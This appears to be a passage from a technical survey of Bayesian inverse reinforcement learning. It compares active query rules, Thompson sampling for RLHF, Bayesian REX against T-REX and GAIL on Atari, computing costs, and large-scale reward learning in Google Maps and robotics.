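A cautious robot that always goes around the carpet never learns whether the carpet matters. It can find out by asking the person, and it can use the posterior to help choose the question.

Volume removal, a rule that Sadigh and co-authors used in 2017, chooses the comparison expected to remove the most probability from the posterior even if the person gives the answer that removes less. If an answer has probability P under reward R, it removes a fraction 1 − P of that reward's probability. The rule averages this fraction over the posterior for each of the two answers, and the smaller average is the comparison's score. The two averages add up to 1, so the highest possible score is 0.5.

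Information gain measures how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty about the reward. The entropy of a two-way answer with probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty, and is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain answer. The expected information gain from a query is the entropy of the answer when its probabilities are averaged over the possible rewards, minus the average of the answer's entropies under each reward. People sometimes err, so some uncertainty about the answer would remain even if the robot knew the reward, and the subtraction removes it.

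Take the posterior after the first demonstration, with 50.6% on the dock-only reward, 37.9% on the carpet-averse one and 11.5% on the carpet-seeking one. The robot can ask the person to compare the western route from C3 with the northern route, or with the short route east from A1. The table gives the probability that the person prefers the western route:

| | Compared with northern route | Compared with route from A1 |
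|---|---|---|
| Dock-only | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Carpet-averse | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Carpet-seeking | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average over the posterior | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Volume removal score | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Information gain | 0.13 bits | 0 bits |

Volume removal selects the comparison with the route from A1, which reveals nothing about the reward, while information gain selects the useful question. Both recordings in the A1 comparison reach the dock without touching the carpet, so they have the same return under every candidate reward. Volume removal doesn't distinguish between answers that are uncertain because the reward is unknown and answers that are uncertain because the options are equally good.

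However, expected information gain is calculated from the posterior, so it can be low even for a query that would reveal the posterior to be wrong. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the samples gave doing nothing a return of 842 or more, while D's mean was 56. If nearly all the samples agree that doing nothing is better, asking the person to compare the two has an expected gain below 0.3 bits. Yet one ranking of a do-nothing recording corrected the posterior. A person testing a learned reward should therefore also ask about behaviour with a suspiciously high predicted return, even when the posterior leaves little doubt about it.

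Evidence from real questions is also mixed. Choosing questions by their expected information gain helped in Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf study, but choosing them by how much the models in an ensemble disagreed didn't help in Gleave and Irving's study.

### Choosing where to ask for a demonstration

The robot can also choose a starting square and ask the person for a demonstration from there. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* picks the start with the highest value at risk, here the 95th percentile of the policy loss. Suppose the robot follows the policy for the mean reward, which goes west from C3 and east from A1. Under the carpet-seeking reward, this policy loses 18 − 6.56 = 11.44 from C3 and 14.58 − 8.10 = 6.48 from A1. That reward has a probability of 11.5%, so these losses are also the 95th percentiles, and the robot asks for a demonstration from C3.

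*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out that a loss from one starting state can come from a mistake made later. The loss of 6.48 from A1 is an example, since even a person who seeks out carpet could reasonably go east first and turn south only at B1. If the person gives just one action per question, asking at A1 would reveal little and asking at B1 would reveal more.

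They also give a counterexample to a 2009 rule by Lopes and co-authors, under which the learner queries the expert in the state where the expert's action probabilities are most uncertain. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 and the second is worth 1. In the other, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. The rule gives the first state a score of 1.0 and the second 0.86, so the learner queries the first state, where the best action is already known.

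Kweon and co-authors (2023) proposed a rule that requests whole trajectories, favoring states where the expert's next action is hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues gave a counterexample with a jail square that no action leads out of. All actions there are equally good, so the expert acts at random and the rule keeps selecting the jail forever. Like volume removal, the rule fails to distinguish the expert's indifference between actions from the learner's lack of knowledge.

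PAC-EIG measures information gain about the apprentice's mistakes. It classifies each alternative action in each state by whether switching to it would bring no gain, a gain within a set tolerance, or a larger gain. It then requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about these classifications. Once a robot has learned to avoid the carpet, PAC-EIG doesn't need further demonstrations to determine whether the carpet's reward is −5 or −10. Reward-EIG, which measures information about the reward itself, would keep requesting them.

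PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A policy meets this standard if, with posterior probability at least 1 − δ, its expected return is within ε of the best possible. Bajgar and colleagues prove that while no policy meets it, some state always offers at least a minimum amount of information. The initial uncertainty is finite, so the questions must eventually succeed. With S states and A actions, the expected number of questions is at most

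4h A² (A − 1)³ S / (δ × (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where h, the initial uncertainty, is at most log(3) × S × A × (A − 1). For the robot's floor, with β = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to about two billion questions. The theorem establishes that the method can't get stuck as the 2023 rule does, but it is no guide to how much of the person's time to plan for. It also assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator with known β and an environment whose transitions are known.

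The experiments needed far fewer questions. Each one used 16 random instances:

- In the grid with the jail, both information rules found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in every instance, while the 2023 rule learned nothing useful.
- On 10 × 10 grids with two possible starting squares, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the policy visits it reached zero loss within 50 single-action questions. It also met the PAC standard with ε and δ both at 0.1.
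- On 8 × 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, the value-at-risk rule did about as well as both information rules.

The theorem covers the unweighted version of PAC-EIG. On the 10 × 10 grids, that version did only about as well as Reward-EIG and the value-at-risk rule, so the advantage came from weighting the states. These tests all used small grids, but QVIRL's Lunar Lander experiment showed that choosing starting states by information or risk can also help in a continuous task.

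### Posterior sampling

Thompson sampling chooses what to try by drawing one hypothesis from the posterior and acting as if it were true. Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, adapt it to comparisons of trajectories. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. Draw a Q-function from the posterior.
2. Follow the best policy for that Q-function and record a trajectory.
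3. Record another trajectory with the policy from the previous round.
4. Ask the person which is better and update the posterior.

On the robot's floor, a draw from the posterior after the first demonstration can send the robot north from C3, west, or onto the carpet to stay. Two draws lead to different routes 59% of the time. Otherwise, the person would see the same route twice and their answer would provide no information. Posterior sampling generates comparisons between policies that might each be optimal, and it tries an option less often as the evidence against it grows. It doesn't search for the best question, as information gain does.

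Thompson sampling is a poor fit where one bad attempt is unacceptable, because it will occasionally sit on the carpet in case the reward there is high. BROIL avoids the carpet because the reward might be very low. Thompson sampling is safer if the trials take place in a simulator and the person only watches recordings.

Feng and Fu prove that the total return lost over T rounds grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on the average loss per round therefore shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons. The bound also grows with the number of steps per episode and with a measure of how complex the set of candidate Q-functions is.

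The bound also grows in proportion to another constant, κ, which is large when preferences give little information about differences in return. Feng and Fu assume that the preference curve has a slope of at least 1/κ over the whole range of possible differences. Their value of κ = 2 for the Bradley-Terry model can't be right, because it requires a slope of at least 0.5 and the slope of that model's curve never exceeds 0.25. With ten steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, returns can differ by 10, where the slope is about 0.000045, so κ has to be about 22,000. The bound still grows with √T, but the guarantee is thousands of times weaker than κ = 2 would imply.

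The proof also requires the set of candidate Q-functions to be closed under the algorithm's updates. Feng and Fu note that closing even a finite set may enlarge it so much that their bound becomes proportional to T, which would allow the average loss to stay constant. They present no experiments and identify computing the posterior as the bottleneck. Bayesian REX could sample reward functions for Atari, but each round would need a new reinforcement learning run to turn the sampled reward into a policy.

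## Scores and computing cost against a single learned reward

Many people learn a reward only to get a policy that performs the task well, and a point estimate may be enough for that. Brown and colleagues compared policies from Bayesian REX with those from two methods that have no posterior, on five Atari games with the score and remaining lives hidden.

One of these methods was T-REX, which fits a single reward network to the same ranking of 12 mediocre recordings. The other was generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy to copy the demonstrator while a second network learns to tell the two apart. GAIL can't use a ranking, so it received ten recordings from the player that had produced the best of the 12. Bayesian REX and T-REX each trained their policies for 50 million frames. The table gives average scores over 30 games:

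| Game | Best demonstration | Bayesian REX, mean reward | Bayesian REX, MAP reward | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 | 0.28 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 | 370 |

With the better of its two rewards, Bayesian REX beat T-REX in three games and the best demonstration in all five. Its lead over T-REX was large in Beam Rider and Breakout, but in Space Invaders it was 86 points, about one standard error given the variation in score between episodes.

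GAIL scored below the best demonstration in every game and close to zero in three of them. These results are little evidence about the value of a posterior, because GAIL is trained to match the demonstrator and had no ranking to learn better play from.

### What the posterior contributed

The MAP reward is a point estimate, like T-REX's reward. In Beam Rider and Breakout, the policy trained on it did as well as the one trained on the mean reward, so averaging over the posterior can't explain why Bayesian REX outscored T-REX in those games. Several other differences between the two methods might explain it.

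The self-supervised training tasks are one difference from T-REX, but the lead doesn't depend on them. When Brown and colleagues trained the encoding on the ranking alone, both of the resulting policies still beat T-REX in Beam Rider, Breakout and Space Invaders.

The two methods also scale their rewards differently. T-REX passes each predicted reward through a sigmoid, which maps it into the range from 0 to 1, before reinforcement learning uses it. Bayesian REX uses the raw reward, because Brown and colleagues found that this gave better policies. A sigmoid can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy alternates between rewards of 0 and 6, while another earns 2 at every step. The first has the higher raw average, 3 against 2, but after the sigmoid the second has the higher average, 0.88 against 0.75. The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, so surviving longer always adds to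 the total reward.

Bayesian REX and T-REX use networks with different layers, and in most games Bayesian REX trained on 60,000 pairs of clips while T-REX used 6,000. These differences could each account for part of the gap in Breakout.

Brown and colleagues took the T-REX scores from the earlier paper by Brown, Goo and colleagues, who ran each game with three random seeds and reported the best average. If scores from separate runs follow a bell curve, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the better of two rewards gives Bayesian REX a similar advantage of about 0.56 standard deviations. The comparison therefore slightly favours T-REX, which makes its 13-point win in Seaquest doubtful and Bayesian REX's large leads more convincing.

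Brown and colleagues also tested Bayesian REX on only five of the eight games in the T-REX experiments, the same five in which T-REX's learned reward had tracked the true score well. They left out Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, although its best demonstration had scored 13,235. A posterior would be especially valuable in such a game if it showed that the reward was unreliable, but the comparison doesn't test this.

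The mean reward did much better than the MAP reward in Enduro and somewhat better in Seaquest, so averaging may have helped there. A single sample, such as the MAP reward, has random values in the dimensions that the recordings leave undetermined, and averaging cancels most of them.

A point estimate can get the same benefit without sampling. Maximising the preference likelihood minus a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector sets the undetermined components to exactly zero, because nonzero values would add to the penalty without improving the fit. Part of the Enduro gap may also be due to chance, since the gap almost disappeared when the encoding came from the ranking alone.

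Brown and colleagues did not train policies on a penalised point estimate with the same encoding and reward scaling, so we can't tell from their scores how much the posterior contributed and how much their other changes did. The scores do make it unlikely that keeping a posterior greatly reduces performance, except perhaps in Enduro.

### The cost of a whole project

For one Atari game, the work divides roughly as follows:

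| Step | Amount | Time | Needed for a point estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 12 recordings | About 30 comparisons | 2 hours of a person's time | Yes |
| Training the encoding | 60,000 updates | 20 to 100 minutes on a GPU | Yes |
| Sampling the posterior | 200,000 proposals | 10 minutes on a laptop | No |
| Training one policy | 50 million frames | More than 10 hours on a GPU | Yes |

The times for ranking and encoding are rough estimates that assume two-minute recordings, rewatched for every comparison, and 20 to 100 milliseconds per update. The times for sampling and policy training follow from the rates that Brown and colleagues report. On these figures, sampling takes ten minutes, less than 2% of the computing time, so a project that uses a point estimate instead saves only that much.

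Labeling can take more work than the table suggests. Brown and colleagues needed no human labels because they took the ranking from the game scores. Brown, Goo and colleagues also tested T-REX with labels from crowd workers, collecting six answers for each pair of recordings. If they covered all 66 pairs, they collected 396 answers per game. After a majority vote, 63% to 88% of the labels agreed with the game score, depending on the game. With these labels, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games, compared with seven when the ranking was correct.

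Even at 88% accuracy, about eight of the 66 labels would be wrong. Bayesian REX would need a lower β, and probably more recordings, to tolerate that many errors.

### When sampling becomes expensive again

The saving disappears if every sampled reward needs its own policy. At ten hours per policy, reinforcement learning would take 11 years for the 9,750 samples that remain after thinning. It would still take 33 days for only the roughly 80 independent draws in an idealised chain.

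Bounding a policy's loss requires these extra policies, because the loss is measured against the best policy under each sampled reward. Neither bounding a policy's return nor running PG-BROIL requires them.

With repeated queries, too, most of the computing time goes to reinforcement learning. Placing one more recording in a ranking of 12 takes at most four comparisons, and rerunning the chain takes ten minutes. But seeing how a policy behaves under the corrected reward requires training it again. Five rounds would take 50 minutes of sampling and at least 50 hours of policy training.

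Policy training is even harder on a physical robot. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that large-scale random exploration is generally impractical in the physical world because of slow interaction, burdensome resets, wear and safety risks. Fifty million Atari frames are about 12.5 million decisions, since the program acts on every fourth frame. A robot making ten decisions per second would have to move continuously for more than 14 days to make that many.

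For some robot tasks, *CRED* can pass its learned reward weights to a trajectory optimiser instead of using reinforcement learning. The optimiser improves one planned path at a time, so a change in the weights doesn't require a new policy. This makes it more practical to compare the best behaviour under several sampled rewards.

### A single reward for the world's roads

The largest inverse reinforcement learning systems learn point estimates of the reward. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million routes travelled with navigation switched on. The model has 200 million states, each a road segment, and its actions are the turns available at the end of the segment.

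The Boltzmann likelihood is feasible at this scale because a road map is an unusually easy control problem. Moves are deterministic and the destination is known, so Dijkstra's algorithm, a fast shortest-path method, finds the best route under any candidate reward. Barnes and colleagues model a driver who considers all possible routes for the next H turns and then takes the best route from there. With H = 1, this becomes the usual Bayesian IRL likelihood. With no limit on H, it becomes maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an older method in which the driver considers every possible route to the destination. H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum entropy method.

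To reduce computation further, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and learned a separate reward for each. They also simplified the road graph, for instance by merging segments where the driver has no choice of turn. This simplification made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on the routes.

Barnes and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of real trips that the suggested route matched exactly. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 16% over the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative gain was 24%. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* describes both gains as improvements in the global match rate, but they had no worldwide data for two-wheelers, so the 24% applies only to a smaller region.

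Barnes and colleagues used Bayesian IRL as one of their baselines, but in its MAP form, so it also returned a single reward. For driving in the test cities, its accuracy was 45.2% with a linear reward and 49.9% with the largest reward model, which adds a neural network and a separate parameter for every road segment. Their own algorithm reached 50.3% with that model. The more detailed reward therefore improved accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, while changing the model of the driver added 0.4 points.

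Sampling a posterior would take a lot of computation here. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters, and a Markov chain that used all the evidence would have to rescore 110 million routes for every proposal. Training the final point estimate took 1.4 GPU-years, so an ensemble of five would take seven GPU-years. Having one reward also simplifies the running service, which stores a number for each segment and prepares shortcuts through the network in advance. It would have to repeat that preparation for every sampled reward used in planning.

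Uncertainty estimates could still be useful on quiet roads. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the resulting penalty. On a lane with the same error and no recorded trips, there would be no evidence to correct it. The point estimate would keep the penalty without indicating that it was untested.

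More data also can't fix every error. Barnes and colleagues warn that some learned rewards will reflect noisy or poor routes instead of what travellers want. People also differ, so one reward per region can't match everyone's trips. Modelling personal preferences would require a separate reward for each person or group, because a posterior over the shared reward would only describe uncertainty about the average traveller.

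### Robots and driving

The other large application that Bajgar and colleagues (2026) cite is driving in heavy traffic, which Phan-Minh and co-authors (2022) worked on with real vehicles. Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL's driving only on a simulated motorway. Their division between Bayesian and other applications isn't entirely consistent, because they list a 2016 robot navigation paper as non-Bayesian although its title includes "Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning".

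For physical robots, *Physical AI* describes HIL-SERL (2025), which combines demonstrations, human corrections that become less frequent, and reward classifiers. A reward classifier is a network that estimates whether the robot has succeeded, so it also provides a single reward. The survey recommends basing rewards on quantities that engineers can verify independently, such as position error or peak force, and checking the rewards against separately assessed outcomes. Where such measurements exist, they can expose a wrong reward without a posterior. They help less with preferences such as how close a robot may come to someone.

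*Asking Smarter Questions*, from October 2026, deals with preferences of that kind. In simulation, a seven-joint arm carries a utensil past a stove and a person, or a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Four of the reward's eight features concern irrelevant objects, such as an apple. The robot first computes a posterior from ten demonstrations. If the demonstrator focused on the laptop and neglected the distance to the person, this posterior can strongly favor rewards that give that distance the wrong weight.

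The method therefore edits the posterior before asking any questions:

- For features that the demonstrator controlled well, it keeps what the demonstrations revealed.
- For neglected features, it discards the estimate and starts again from a flat prior.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it pulls the weights towards zero.

The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain, which now favours the neglected features. It can also tell the person which features to consider.

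With few questions, the edited prior did up to 30.8% better than standard active preference learning. In a user study, the edited prior and the explanations each significantly improved the recovered reward. Both methods in the simulation comparison keep a posterior, so the gain doesn't establish an advantage over point estimates. But the method depends on knowing which weights are still uncertain, which a point estimate doesn't provide. The eight features were also given in advance, which leaves out the hard part of learning from images.

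### How far each approach has reached

The following table compares the largest demonstrations:

| Method | Observation | What the posterior covers | Evidence | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | One of 1,000 states | 1,000 rewards | Actions | Random decision problems |
| ValueWalk | 8 numbers | About 900 network weights | Actions | Lunar Lander |
| *Asking Smarter Questions* | 8 features of a path | 8 weights | 10 demonstrations, then comparisons | Simulated robot arm |
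| PreferenceEKF | Simulated robot states or image embeddings | 200 coordinates | 60 comparisons | 12 control tasks |
| Bayesian REX | 28,224 pixel values | 64 weights | 66 comparisons | Five Atari games |
| QVIRL | 28,224 pixel values | Q-values and rewards | 20 expert trajectories | Two Atari games |
| T-REX | 28,224 pixel values | None | 66 comparisons | Eight Atari games |
| Google Maps | One of 200 million road segments | None | 110 million routes | Route suggestions worldwide |

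A method can have a small posterior even when its observations are large. Bayesian REX accepts as many pixels as QVIRL but infers a posterior over only 64 numbers. QVIRL outputs a distribution over Q-values for any screen, but it does so with a single fitted set of network weights.

The amount of evidence differs even more than the size of the problem. Barnes and colleagues used more than a million times as many routes as Bayesian REX used comparisons. A posterior matters most when evidence is scarce, so the small scale of the Bayesian experiments isn't by itself evidence against the approach. But the experiments don't show whether the uncertainty estimates would remain accurate with a robot's camera images and a person's inconsistent answers.

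### When one reward is enough

A point estimate is enough when the same behaviour is optimal under all the reasonably probable rewards in the situations the policy will encounter. This is true of the dock-only and carpet-averse rewards if the robot always starts at A1, but not if it may start at C3.

Google Maps probably comes close to this condition on busy roads, where many trips constrain the reward. Mistakes also do little harm there, because drivers can ignore a suggestion and engineers can compare suggested routes with new trips. In Atari games, researchers can also detect a bad policy after training, by looking at the game score. A household robot may have no such score, so people may not discover that its reward is wrong until it makes a serious mistake.

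Computing time justifies a point estimate when the reward has millions of parameters or when each proposed reward requires solving a hard control problem. When the evidence consists of comparisons and the features are frozen, sampling adds only ten minutes to a project of more than ten hours, so saving time does little to justify a point estimate. Someone who only wants the highest expected return can train on the mean reward and discard the samples, but performance bounds, cautious policies and well-chosen questions all require some record of the uncertainty.

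Before relying on a single reward, an engineer can sample a few rewards that fit the evidence and check whether they rank the candidate policies in the same order. If the rankings differ, a point estimate is risky. Matching rankings are weaker evidence that it is safe, because the sampled rewards can share an error, as they did in Seaquest.
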